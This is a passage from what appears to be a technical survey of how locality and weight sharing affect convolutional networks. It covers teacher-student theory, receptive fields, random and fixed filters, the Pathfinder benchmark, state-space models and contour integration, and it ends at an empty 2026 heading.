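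Locality can also decide whether training works at all. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied inputs of n bits whose label depends on k consecutive bits at a fixed but unknown position, where k is about log n. Gradient descent trains a convolutional network on this task with a number of units and steps that grows as a power of n, while a fully connected network has to grow faster than any power of n. The hard case is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of −1s among the k bits is even or odd. The random starting weights of a fully connected network favor no particular set of k bits, so the average squared size of its first gradient shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of such sets. With n = 1,024 and k = 10, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ sets, only 1,015 of them consecutive, and the gradient is too small to guide training. Weight sharing gives no benefit here, because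 the pattern doesn't move and the proof for the convolutional network also works for a locally connected one.

### How weight sharing changes the course of training

Bounds describe how much data is enough or too little, but not what happens during training. Mori and Weber calculated this exactly for a teacher–student model, in which a fixed network (the teacher) produces the labels and another network (the student) learns to reproduce them. The input has P positions with D features each, like a feature map in a deeper layer of a convolutional network. The teacher applies one filter at all P positions, passes each response through an S-shaped function and adds up the results. Positions wrap around at the ends, so shifting the input never changes the label, and the assumption behind weight sharing is exactly true.

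One student is convolutional, and the other is locally connected, with the same windows but a separate filter for each of the P windows. Training uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. When D is large and P stays fixed, a small set of differential equations describes each student's error over time, and they already match simulations at D = 1,000.

If the positions are uncorrelated, the two students go through exactly the same sequence of errors, but the convolutional one is P times faster:

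error of the locally connected student after P·t examples = error of the convolutional student after t examples

With P = 4, the locally connected student needs 4,000 examples to reach the error that the convolutional student reaches after 1,000. It needs P times as many because each example corrects the shared filter from all P positions, but corrects each separate filter only from its own. Mori and Weber's result holds throughout training and at any fixed learning rate (the size of each update) if the students start from matching weights. Random starting weights match closely when D is large.

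Mori and Weber report that *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) contains a related result for a filter that spans all the input patches. Weight sharing again cuts the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches, and so does augmenting the data with shifted copies of the training examples. The saving therefore doesn't strictly require building the assumption into the network.

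Mori and Weber also varied the size of the student's filter to measure the value of locality. A convolutional student whose filter is exactly as wide as the teacher's needs a number of examples proportional to D, while one with a wider filter needs a number proportional to D log D. They found this by solving the equations numerically, not by proof. The extra log D factor comes from a plateau in training. A wider filter can match the teacher in several ways, since the true filter can sit at its left end, its right end or in between. Early in training, the student mixes these solutions symmetrically and its error stops falling. Random starting weights give it a slight asymmetry of order 1/√D, which then grows exponentially. Growing from 1/√D to a fixed size takes time proportional to log D, so the plateau lasts that long.

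This cost is modest. When D rises from a million to ten billion, log D rises by only two-thirds.

### When weight sharing loses

Neighbouring parts of a real image usually resemble each other. Mori and Weber modelled this by giving every pair of positions the same correlation c. This doesn't change the task, and sharing weights is still the correct assumption. But with c = 0.5 and the same learning rate for both students, the locally connected student learned faster, despite having four times as many weights.

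It also ends up with a lower error when the labels contain random noise. Because each update follows a noisy label, a constant learning rate keeps the weights moving slightly around the correct values, which leaves a permanent error. In the convolutional student, one imprecise filter makes the same mistake at every position, and if the inputs at those positions are correlated, the mistakes tend to add up. The locally connected student has independent mistakes in each filter, and these partly cancel. For small learning rates, the remaining error of the convolutional student divided by that of the locally connected one is

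1 + (P − 1)·c·√(1 + 2T) / √((1 + T)² − T²c²)

where T measures the size of the teacher's weights. With c = 0 the ratio is 1. With P = 6, T = 1 and c = 0.5 it is 3.24.

Comparing the two students at the same learning rate is questionable, though, since each network can be trained with its own settings. Mori and Weber therefore gave each student the constant rate that minimised its error after a given amount of training. The locally connected student still had the lower error when training was short, and the convolutional student had the lower error when training was long. The stronger the correlation, the later the convolutional student overtook the other. For every c above zero that they tried, the convolutional student's best rate was lower than the locally connected student's. The permanent error is proportional to the learning rate, so a lower rate can more than offset the ratio above.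 The convolutional student can use a lower rate because it approaches the teacher faster at small rates.

The locally connected student leads early partly because it starts with a smaller error. Both students give random answers before training, but the convolutional student's outputs at different positions are correlated, so they add up to larger errors. With P = 4, T = 1 and c = 0.5, Mori and Weber's formulas give starting errors of 6.5 for the convolutional student and 4.6 for the locally connected one.

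The locally connected student's lead doesn't last long. Their approximate formula for the switching point agrees well with the numerical solution. For four positions, filters one position wide, T = 1 and label noise of variance 1, it puts the switch at about c/0.24 × D examples, or roughly 2D for c = 0.5. The locally connected student has 4D weights to learn, compared with D for the convolutional student, so it loses its lead while it still has fewer examples than weights. Sharing wins in the long run here because the positions do not differ, unlike in the earlier crossover example, where sharing won with little data and lost with much.

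### Depth, pooling and real images

Lahoti and colleagues, like Mori and Weber, analysed networks that have a single layer of filters and add up the filters' outputs. Deep networks combine features across several layers, and the data savings there could be larger or smaller. Lahoti and colleagues also placed only one pattern in each image, whereas photographs often contain several objects. They suggested studying deeper networks and images with several patterns as future work.

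Wang and Wu's theorems cover deep networks whose layers each halve the size of the map. Wang and Wu prove that such a convolutional network can learn any sufficiently regular function of a few inputs from about log²d examples, where d is the total number of inputs, even if those few are at opposite ends of the signal. In an experiment with 4,096 inputs and 400 examples, a six-layer convolutional network learned the sum of the first and last inputs and predicted new examples well. A small fully connected network and ordinary linear regression both fitted the training examples but failed on new ones. The theorem applies to a network that minimises its training error plus a penalty on the weights, but it does not prove that gradient descent finds this minimum. The experiment is some evidence that it can, since Wang and Wu used Adam without a penalty.

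Pooling matters less in these theorems than the choice of method might suggest. Wang and Wu state that their results hold whether the network shrinks its maps by stride, average pooling or max pooling. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, study networks with one convolutional layer, global pooling and a linear output. For average pooling, among others, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

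test error ≤ training error + 2bM₁M₂/√m + 4√(2 log(4/δ)/m)

Here m is the number of examples, b is the length of the longest input, and M₁ and M₂ limit the size of the output weights and the filters. The numbers of positions and channels do not appear. Their bounds for max pooling depend mildly on such numbers, but they suspect that this dependence comes from the proof.

A similar bound holds for some kinds of weight sharing that are not translation equivariant, so part of the saving in training data may come from reusing weights rather than from respecting the symmetry. Small filters improve the bound further. Because it is an upper bound on the gap between training and test error, it doesn't show that another architecture would do worse, and a network with a poorly chosen form of sharing could still have a high training error.

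The largest omission is real images. In Mori and Weber's model, the inputs follow a bell curve, contain no objects, and are equally correlated at any distance, whereas in photographs the correlation fades with distance. Their equations allow for this, but the results above assume uniform correlation. They also train on each example only once, so a network can't memorise its training set as it might after many passes over a fixed set of photographs. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), theory doesn't yet fully explain why convolutional networks outperform fully connected ones or how much each part of the architecture contributes. The factors of k, d and P above apply to tasks built to satisfy the assumptions exactly, so the saving on a photograph collection has to be measured.

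## Locality and what a small filter can see

Locality and weight sharing are separate restrictions on a layer's weights. Let W(p, q) be the weight that connects position q in one layer to position p in the next. Locality means that W(p, q) is zero whenever q is more than Δ rows or columns away from p. Weight sharing means that W(p, q) depends only on the offset q − p. A locally connected layer is local but doesn't share weights, while a convolution with a filter as large as the image shares weights but isn't local.

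Since stacked layers can combine distant pixels, the cost of locality depends on how fast the receptive field grows with depth.

### The receptive-field formula

To find the receptive field of a unit, start at the unit and work backwards. Suppose it depends on r adjacent positions in some layer, whose filters are k wide and have stride s. The windows of those r positions start s apart, so together they cover s(r − 1) + k positions in the layer below. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, credits this rule to Araujo and colleagues. Starting from r = 1 and applying it down to the image gives

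r = 1 + Σ over layers l of (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Each convolutional layer widens the receptive field by k − 1 steps, where k is the filter width and the length of a step in pixels is the product of all earlier strides. Pooling layers widen it in the same way, with k as the width of the pooling window.

With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, the formula reduces to r = 1 + 2n for n layers, so spanning 150 pixels takes 75 layers (r = 151). Larger strides greatly reduce the number of layers needed. If the first four layers have a stride of 2 and the rest a stride of 1, eight layers reach 1 + 2(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) + 4 × 2 × 16 = 159 pixels, but the final map is 16 times coarser than the image. Dilated convolution, which leaves gaps between the pixels a filter samples, also widens the receptive field.

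### The effective receptive field

The formula gives the pixels that can affect a unit, but not how much each one does. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that most of these pixels have little effect. A pixel influences a unit along paths through the layers, and a central pixel has many more paths than one at the edge. With three layers of 3-wide filters, the seven pixels in a row have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the unit. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 1 path out of 729 and the central pixel has 49.

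Luo and colleagues measured influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to each pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. If all weights are equal and the layers are linear, this derivative is proportional to the number of paths. The path counts follow the same distribution as a sum of n independent random steps, so for large n they form a bell curve with standard deviation

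σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

For the 75-layer stack, σ is √50, or about 7 pixels. About 96 percent of the influence in a row comes from the central 29 of the 151 pixels. In the image, about 92 percent comes from a 29×29 square, which is 4 percent of the receptive field's area. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field, as opposed to the theoretical one that the formula gives. (*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead calls the theoretical field "effective".) The theoretical field grows in proportion to n, but the effective one grows only in proportion to √n. The stack would need about 2,100 layers for two standard deviations on either side to span 150 pixels.

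Real networks are nonlinear and have unequal weights. Luo and colleagues extended the result to random weights and, under an additional independence assumption, to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In their simulations the effective field grew as n^0.56, close to the predicted n^0.5. Putting more weight on the rim of each filter widens the field only a little. Even putting all the weight on the four corners would raise σ in the 75-layer example from 7.1 to 8.7.

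Training widens the effective receptive field, but not to its theoretical size. Luo and colleagues trained a network to segment street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, but the effective field still did not fill the image.

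### Larger filters

According to the formula for σ, the effective field grows linearly with filter width, so a few wide filters should enlarge it more than many narrow ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, tested this with a network called RepLKNet. To keep wide filters practical, they used depthwise convolution, in which each filter reads a single channel and separate 1×1 layers mix the channels. Widening the filters from 3×3 to as much as 31×31 then increased the number of parameters by only 10 percent. They compared trained RepLKNets with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks built mainly from 3×3 filters, by locating the pixels that contribute to the central unit of the final map. The table gives the share of a 1024×1024 image covered by the central area that holds half or nearly all of the total contribution.

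| Network | Largest filters in the main stages | Area with 50% of contribution | Area with 99% of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3×3 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3×3 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 13×13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 31×31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

The 51 extra layers of ResNet-152 barely enlarge the area that holds half the contribution, as the square-root law would suggest.

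Wider filters also improved accuracy, but the gains differed by task. Going from 3×3 to 31×31 raised RepLKNet's accuracy on ImageNet classification from 82.11 to 83.07 percent, with nearly all of the gain reached by 13×13. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset, the mean intersection over union (mIoU) rose from 46.05 to 49.17 and kept increasing beyond 13×13. mIoU is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference partly to context, since labelling a pixel often depends on its wider surroundings.

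Experiments by Ding and colleagues also support locality. A 13×13 filter can do everything that a 9×9 filter can, yet the wider filters were slightly less accurate on ImageNet in MobileNet V2, a small network, at 72.53 percent against 72.67. Training a 3×3 filter alongside each 13×13 one and merging the two afterwards raised accuracy to 73.24 percent. The merged network has the same form as before, so the small filters only helped training find better weights. A larger RepLKNet trained on 73 million images was just as accurate without the small filters. The emphasis on nearby pixels thus helped when data were limited but was unnecessary when they were plentiful.

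Designers have since tried even wider filters. *WBMM* (2026) cites networks with 51×51 and 101×101 filters, but also a 2024 study that found 13×13 to be a strong choice across several kinds of data. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 filters to widen the bell-shaped pattern of influence while keeping its shape.

### Shuffling the pixels

Locality helps only if neighbouring pixels are related. When Dive into Deep Learning tested this by shuffling the pixels, LeNet lost about four points of accuracy and its lead over the fully connected network.

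However, the shuffle undermines weight sharing as well as locality. A filter then covers 25 pixels from scattered places, and the pattern of scatter differs at every position, so there is no longer a reason to use the same weights everywhere. The drop therefore results from both assumptions being false.

The drop in accuracy is much larger on harder images. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan used a deeper network of 3×3 filters modelled on VGG16. The baseline was a fully connected network made of only that network's last layers. The table shows the best test accuracy of each, in percent.

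| Dataset | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

On all three datasets, the convolutional network goes from clearly ahead to slightly behind. The photographs probably suffer most because their objects are not centred and their backgrounds vary, so the value of a pixel at a fixed position is a poor clue to the class. Accuracy stays far above the 10 percent expected from random guessing because the pixels of every image are rearranged in the same way, which preserves the differences between classes. The convolutional networks trained on shuffled and original photographs make similar mistakes, and both confuse cats with dogs most often.

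Ivan also varied the amount of disorder. Cutting each photograph into a 4×4 grid and shuffling the tiles lowered accuracy considerably, even though each 8×8-pixel tile stayed intact. Swapping pixels only within a limited distance lowered accuracy more as that distance grew. A small network with two layers of dilated 4×4 filters reached 62 percent accuracy on fully shuffled photographs, better than both networks in the table. Ivan's explanation is that shuffling turns short-range correlations into long-range ones, which wider filters are more likely to detect.

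### Local, hierarchically local and global tasks

Whether locality helps depends on the question as well as the images. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Local Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, sort tasks into three kinds. In a local task, such as estimating an image's average colour, a simple weighted sum of pixel values is enough and their arrangement doesn't matter. In a hierarchically local task, the answer comes from combining a few neighbouring values, then a few neighbouring results, and so on up. For eight inputs, such a function could be

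g(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

A global task, such as deciding whether a point is inside a closed curve, has no such breakdown.

Theory predicts that a deep network wired like a hierarchically local function needs far fewer units to approximate it than a shallow network does. The bound for approximating a function of n inputs to accuracy ε is of order ε⁻ⁿ units for a network with one hidden layer, and of order (n − 1)ε⁻² for a deep network that follows the tree above. With n = 8 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 million and 700 units. Deza and colleagues stress that this exponential reduction comes from locality, not weight sharing. Sharing one function within each level of the tree would only cut the number of functions from seven to three.

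This is a count of units, not training examples, and it compares deep networks with shallow ones. For training examples, the results of Lahoti and colleagues gave the two assumptions similar value. A deep fully connected network contains the tree as a special case, so the remaining question is whether training would find it. In a preliminary experiment, Deza and colleagues initialized fully connected layers as convolutions plus a few stray long-range connections, about 4,100 in the first layer on top of 72,900 local ones. The stray weights grew during training instead of fading, so gradient descent did not restore locality even when it started very close to it.

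To test the classification, they trained a 121-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, five times each, on 32×32 images with and without shuffled pixels.

| Task | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour (squared error) | 4.23 | 3.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
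| Type of scene (accuracy, %) | 61.9 | 40.1 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Type of object (accuracy, %) | 86.2 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 62.9 |

Shuffling did not significantly affect colour estimation, where the convolutional network had the larger error throughout. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 22 points on scenes and 29 on objects. When the researchers instead cut the image into quarters, shuffled the quarters, and repeated this inside each quarter, accuracy fell gradually with each round, as expected if the structure that matters exists at several scales.

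The two networks differ in depth, size and training time as well as in locality, so the comparison between them is loose. The effect of shuffling on the same network is firmer evidence. Deza and colleagues did not train any network on a global task. They rely on other work for their claim that feed-forward networks cannot do such tasks. Tests such as Pathfinder, in which a network must judge whether two marks lie on the same curve, examine that claim more directly.

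### Filters that nobody trains

Several experiments suggest that the patterns small filters learn to detect matter less than they seem to. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split each convolution into depthwise filters, which combine neighbouring positions, and 1×1 layers, which combine channels. They then left one part at its random starting values and trained the other. Networks with only the 1×1 layers trained came close to fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap closed on the CIFAR datasets as they added channels. Networks with only the spatial filters trained did far worse.

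The reason is partly algebraic. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, point out that a weighted sum of filtered images is the same as one image filtered by the weighted sum of the filters:

c₁(F₁ ∗ X) + c₂(F₂ ∗ X) + … = (c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + …) ∗ X

A 3×3 filter has nine weights, and nine random filters are almost certain to be linearly independent, so they can be combined with suitable coefficients c to produce any 3×3 filter. Cazenavette and colleagues' modified ResNets had exactly nine random filters per input channel. Without nonlinear steps between the random filters and the 1×1 layers, the 1×1 layers could build every filter that an ordinary convolution can, with the same number of trainable weights.

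Gavrikov and Keuper's results on ImageNet fit this account. An 18-layer ResNet reached 72.60 percent with trained filters and only 37.85 percent with random ones. Adding a trained 1×1 layer after every spatial layer raised the random-filter result to 61.28 percent, and also using 64 times as many random filters raised it to 72.46 percent. Random filters without trained mixing also fell well short in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), where a three-layer network reached 74.8 percent on CIFAR-10 with random filters throughout, against 89.3 percent with learned ones.

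Cazenavette and colleagues also gave every channel the same nine random filters. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though these filters can be combined into any 3×3 filter. The researchers attribute the drop to the filters covering too few spatial frequencies, though the nonlinear steps or the difficulty of training could also play a part. Filters that pass each pixel through unchanged failed almost completely, so the network needs to combine neighbouring pixels somehow.

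None of this is evidence against locality, because a frozen random filter still has zeros outside its window and the same weights at every position. Only the values inside the window are random. Gavrikov and Keuper's tests with wider filters come closest to showing what the window contributes. With 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 filters, the gap between random and trained filters grew, and closing it took more combinations. Trained wide filters varied mostly in their central weights, while random filters and sums of them spread their weight evenly. A wide filter therefore has to learn the preference for nearby pixels that a 3×3 window imposes from the start.

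Well-chosen fixed filters can even outperform trained ones when data are scarce. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) extracted eight 7×7 patterns from trained networks, mostly smooth blobs and edge detectors. They then trained a new network from scratch using only those eight patterns, frozen, with a trainable constant for each filter and trainable 1×1 layers. It reached 82.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 82.5 percent for the same network with 6,624 trainable filters. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports the same accuracy for the eight patterns, and 82.5 percent for versions built from mathematical formulas. The advantage of fixed filters over trained ones was much larger on smaller datasets, where a smaller version of the network was used.

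| Dataset | Training images | All filters trained | Eight frozen patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 3,680 | 36.3% | 66.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Part of this advantage comes from ImageNet, because the eight patterns were taken from networks trained on it. ImageNet training can't explain all of the advantage, since copying all the filters from an ImageNet-trained network gave only 73.2 percent on Flowers and 56.0 percent on Pets. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) found a similar effect with 16 fixed 3×3 filters, which beat a trained 18-layer ResNet by almost 10 points on the object dataset Caltech101 and by 7 on a flower dataset.

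## Tasks that depend on distant parts of an image

Some questions about an image can be answered only by combining information from distant parts of it. For example, whether two stations on a metro map are on the same line depends on every stretch of line between them. A convolutional network can combine distant pixels only through many layers or wide filters, so these questions can be used to measure how much locality hurts its performance.

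### The Pathfinder challenge

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) built such a test, called Pathfinder, in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*. Each image shows curved paths of white dashes and two white circles on a black background. The network must decide whether the circles mark the two ends of one path. The three datasets use paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes, and each has a million images of 150×150 pixels, 900,000 of them for training.

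The design removes easy clues. Every image has two full-length paths, with both circles on the same path in positive images and one circle on each path in negative images. The two paths start close together, because otherwise the circles would tend to be further apart in negative images. Distractor paths a third as long bring the total to 150 dashes. With 9-dash paths, the two main paths contain 18 dashes and 44 distractors contain the other 132. The number of possible path shapes grows exponentially with length, so memorising them is impractical.

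Linsley and colleagues put different networks between a fixed first layer of 7×7 filters and a final stage that takes the maximum of each feature map. The feed-forward networks had one, three or five convolutional layers with filters of 10×10, 15×15 or 20×20. One variant of the 15×15 network used dilated filters, and another used a non-local operation, which lets all positions in a map interact at once. The researchers also trained ResNets and three networks designed for labelling pixels, and compared all of these with a single recurrent layer, the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU).

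| Network | Parameters relative to the hGRU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 1 | No better than chance on 9 or 14 dashes |
| Three convolutional layers | up to 10 | Learned 9 dashes except with 10×10 filters; little progress on 14 |
| Five convolutional layers | up to 10 | Only 20×20 filters came close on 14 dashes, and learned slowly |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | not compared here | Did not solve the challenge |
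| ResNet-152 | nearly 1,000 | Solved all three lengths |
| Fully convolutional network | 200 | Solved all three lengths |
| U-Net | over 350 | Solved all three lengths |
| SegNet | 400 | High accuracy on all three lengths |
| hGRU, eight passes | 1 | Solved all three lengths |

Locality explains only part of this pattern. If every layer has a stride of 1, the five-layer networks have theoretical receptive fields of 52, 77 and 102 pixels for the three filter sizes, and only the network with the widest field came close on the longest paths. But dilated filters and the non-local operation made no discernible difference, and ResNet-50 failed even though its theoretical receptive field is wider than the image. The number of parameters also mattered, since a 152-layer ResNet with half the usual number failed on 14 dashes.

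The three pixel-labelling networks show that convolution with small filters can solve Pathfinder in a single pass. All three used an encoder called VGG16, which is built from 3×3 filters. Linsley and colleagues showed that most feed-forward designs solve the task inefficiently, using hundreds of times more parameters than a network with a better-suited structure.

### A convolutional layer that runs in a loop

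The hGRU is modelled on connections between neurons within one layer of the visual cortex. It receives the responses X of the preceding convolutional layer, which stay fixed, and keeps a memory H with one value per position and channel. Each pass through the loop has four steps:

1. A gate, a set of learned multipliers between 0 and 1, selects which parts of H to use. A 15×15 filter W then combines the selected values around each position into C.
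2. The layer subtracts this surrounding activity from its input: A = tanh(X − C·(αH + μ)). The function tanh squashes values into the range from −1 to 1. Because H appears in the formula, the effect of the surroundings depends on how active the unit already is.
3. The same filter W combines the values of A around each position into D, and the layer computes a candidate for its new memory: tanh(κA + βD + ωAD).
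4. A second gate decides, for each value, how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the candidate to take. The next pass starts from the result.

The Greek letters are learned numbers. Each pass contains two 15×15 convolutions, so information can travel 14 pixels further in every direction. The layer needed more passes for longer paths: 4 for 6 dashes, 6 for 9 dashes and 8 for 14 dashes. Linsley and colleagues suggest that activity spreads along the path from one end while the layer suppresses the distractors. People also take longer to trace longer curves. Looping alone was not enough to match the hGRU, since a standard gated recurrent unit, which lacks the separate subtraction step, did worse, as did versions of the hGRU without some of its terms.

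The hGRU still has local filters and the same weights at every position. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020), Linsley, Ashok and colleagues tested how small the filters could be. They changed the task to marking every pixel of the path that starts at a white dot, and scored the networks by intersection over union. On 14-dash paths, an hGRU with 3×3 filters and 300 passes did nearly as well as one with 15×15 filters. Small filters are therefore enough for this task if the network makes enough passes.

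The same experiments compared the loop with an ordinary deep network. The researchers gave each pass of a six-pass hGRU its own weights, which turned it into a feed-forward network with the same reach and three times as many parameters. After training on 200,000 images each, the feed-forward network scored 0.78 and the hGRU scored 0.98. The likely reason is that tracing a path means applying one rule, "continue to the next dash", repeatedly. Sharing weights between passes builds that repetition into the network, just as sharing weights between positions builds in translation equivariance. The hGRU therefore has a stronger prior than the feed-forward network, and that prior fits the task.

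Training a network with loops takes a lot of memory because the standard method stores the result of every pass. The researchers could fit at most six passes in their graphics card's 12 gigabytes of memory. Another method, recurrent backpropagation, needs only the loop's final, settled state, but the ordinary hGRU did not settle reliably and scored between 0.50 and 0.71. Linsley and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each pass to shrink the differences between possible states. With this penalty, a 20-pass hGRU reached 0.95, and 80-pass versions scored above 0.90 on paths of 14, 20 and 25 dashes. Networks trained by the standard method did poorly on the longer paths. A network trained with the penalty on 14 dashes also did better on 20 and 25 dashes than one trained without it.

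Recurrence also reduced the training data needed for photographs, at least in one task. In *Recurrent Neural Circuits for Contour Detection*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020) added loops within and between the layers of a convolutional network that finds the outlines of objects. When trained on all 200 photographs in the training set and artificially varied copies of them, it matched the best feed-forward network. When trained on only ten of the photographs, without varied copies, it was more accurate.

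### Wider filters and longer sequences

Instead of taking more steps, a network can cover more of the image in each step. Freddi, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Orthogonal Convolutions for Long-Range Integration of Features*, trained shallow networks on 128×128 Pathfinder images with five times the usual number of distractors. A plain convolutional network stayed at chance with filters 4, 8 and 12 pixels wide, apart from one run on the shortest paths. With 20-pixel filters, it learned the task at all three path lengths. Three layers of 12-pixel filters span 34 pixels, while three layers of 20-pixel filters span 58, so the small filters were the problem in a network this shallow.

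Freddi and colleagues compared this network with CycleNet, which has the same number of weights but slides its filters along different axes. The first layer covers rows and columns as usual, the second covers columns and channels, and the third covers rows and channels. After these three layers, every output can depend on every pixel. CycleNet learned the task with small filters too, reaching nearly 100 percent accuracy in the best cases, although its accuracy fell as the paths grew longer. With 20-pixel filters, the plain network did as well or better. The plain network's results look better than those of Linsley and colleagues, whose three-layer network with 20×20 filters failed on 14 dashes. One probable reason is that Linsley's network had only nine filters per layer, while Freddi's plain network had 128 channels.

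Path-X, a 128×128 version of Pathfinder, requires the network to connect inputs that are much farther apart. It is part of the Long Range Arena, a set of benchmarks for models that process long sequences, and the network receives the image as one sequence of 16,384 pixels. If the sequence runs row by row, two pixels that touch vertically are 128 steps apart, so the network has to learn which pixels are neighbors before it can follow a path. According to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), older recurrent networks could not process sequences longer than a few thousand steps.

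State-space models were the first architectures to do well on the benchmark. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, describe one called S4D. It updates a state x with each new input u and computes an output y from the state:

x_k = A·x_(k−1) + B·u_k  y_k = C·x_k

Substituting the first equation into itself gives

y_k = CB·u_k + CAB·u_(k−1) + CA²B·u_(k−2) + …

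S4D uses a convolution whose filter is as long as the sequence, with weights computed from three small matrices. It keeps weight sharing but gives up locality, so its success on long sequences is evidence that weight sharing is not what makes them hard. Its memory depends on a learned step size Δ. If a stored value decays at rate 1, it falls to about 37 percent of its original size after 1/Δ steps, so carrying information across the 16,384 pixels of Path-X takes a Δ of about 0.00006. Yu and Erichson attribute S4D's long memory to the fact that it can learn such small values of Δ.

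A model can have a long reach and still do poorly on these tasks. In Mamba, a later state-space model, each input sets the step size, which controls how quickly the model forgets earlier inputs. This suits language, where a few words carry most of the meaning, but there is little reason for pixels of a particular brightness to make a model forget the rest of an image. Yu and Erichson prove that a single large input can almost erase the influence of everything before it, and that Mamba's training becomes less stable than S4D's as sequences get longer. Mamba did poorly on the Long Range Arena until they split its inputs into separately controlled blocks, added a term that does not depend on the input and lowered some learning rates. The modified model outperformed S4D.

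Transformers can connect any two pixels in their first layer, yet they did poorly on the benchmark when trained from random weights. Amos, Berant and Gupta found that much of this gap came from the starting weights. They first trained the networks to restore corrupted, unlabeled inputs from the same tasks, then trained them on the labels. Plain transformers then matched S4, the predecessor of S4D, so they could already represent a solution that ordinary training didn't find. The same pretraining improved state-space models on PathX-256, which uses 256×256 images.

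Scores on the Long Range Arena are an uncertain measure of long-range ability. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* that most of the performance on the benchmark comes from short-range dependencies, but Pathfinder seems to be one of its less local tasks. The model in *mGRADE* (2025) learns how far back in a sequence to look. The distances it learned were more scattered on 32×32 Pathfinder images than on natural images, especially in the deeper layers.

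### Comparing shapes and joining fragments

In a same-different task, the network has to decide whether two shapes in an image are identical. The shapes may be far apart, and no path connects them. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) found in *Not-So-CLEVR* that feed-forward networks had more difficulty with this than with judging how shapes were arranged. The networks failed when the images varied too much to memorise.

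Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, that some pretrained transformers learned the relation and applied it almost perfectly to kinds of images absent from their task training. The 2018 failures were in networks that began with random weights, so they don't prove that a single pass can't make the comparison.

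Contour integration, the joining of separate fragments into one outline, allows a broader comparison of architecture and data. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) had 50 people identify everyday objects from 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3 percent. They replaced each object's outline with between 12 and 100 percent of the maximum number of fragments. Some participants saw short line segments that followed the outline, and others saw dots with no direction. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second.

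The researchers gave the same images to 1,038 models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some models could answer directly, but the researchers also fitted a simple classifier to every model's internal features, using 120 extra fragmented images for each condition. The table shows accuracies calculated from curves they fitted to the results of people and of existing pretrained models.

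| Fragments kept | People | Models with a fitted classifier | Models answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

The fitted models matched people when there were few fragments, but they gained much less from each added fragment. Accuracy correlated strongly with the size of a model's training set (0.81) and less with the amount of computation per image (0.33). The type of architecture mattered much less than either. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o came close without any fitting.

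People did better with line segments than with dots, which indicates that they used the fragments' direction to join them. Models showed the same preference, and it grew with the size of the training set. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that models may learn contour integration from large amounts of data, so it need not be built in. The evidence is a correlation, though. The researchers trained about half of the models themselves, but mostly on smaller datasets, and the models trained on billions of images differ from the others in more than their data. Experiments on narrower training are less encouraging. Lonnqvist and colleagues cite Funke and colleagues (2021), who further trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to tell open contours from closed ones. It did well on images like those it had trained on and very badly on others.

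### Path following in 2026

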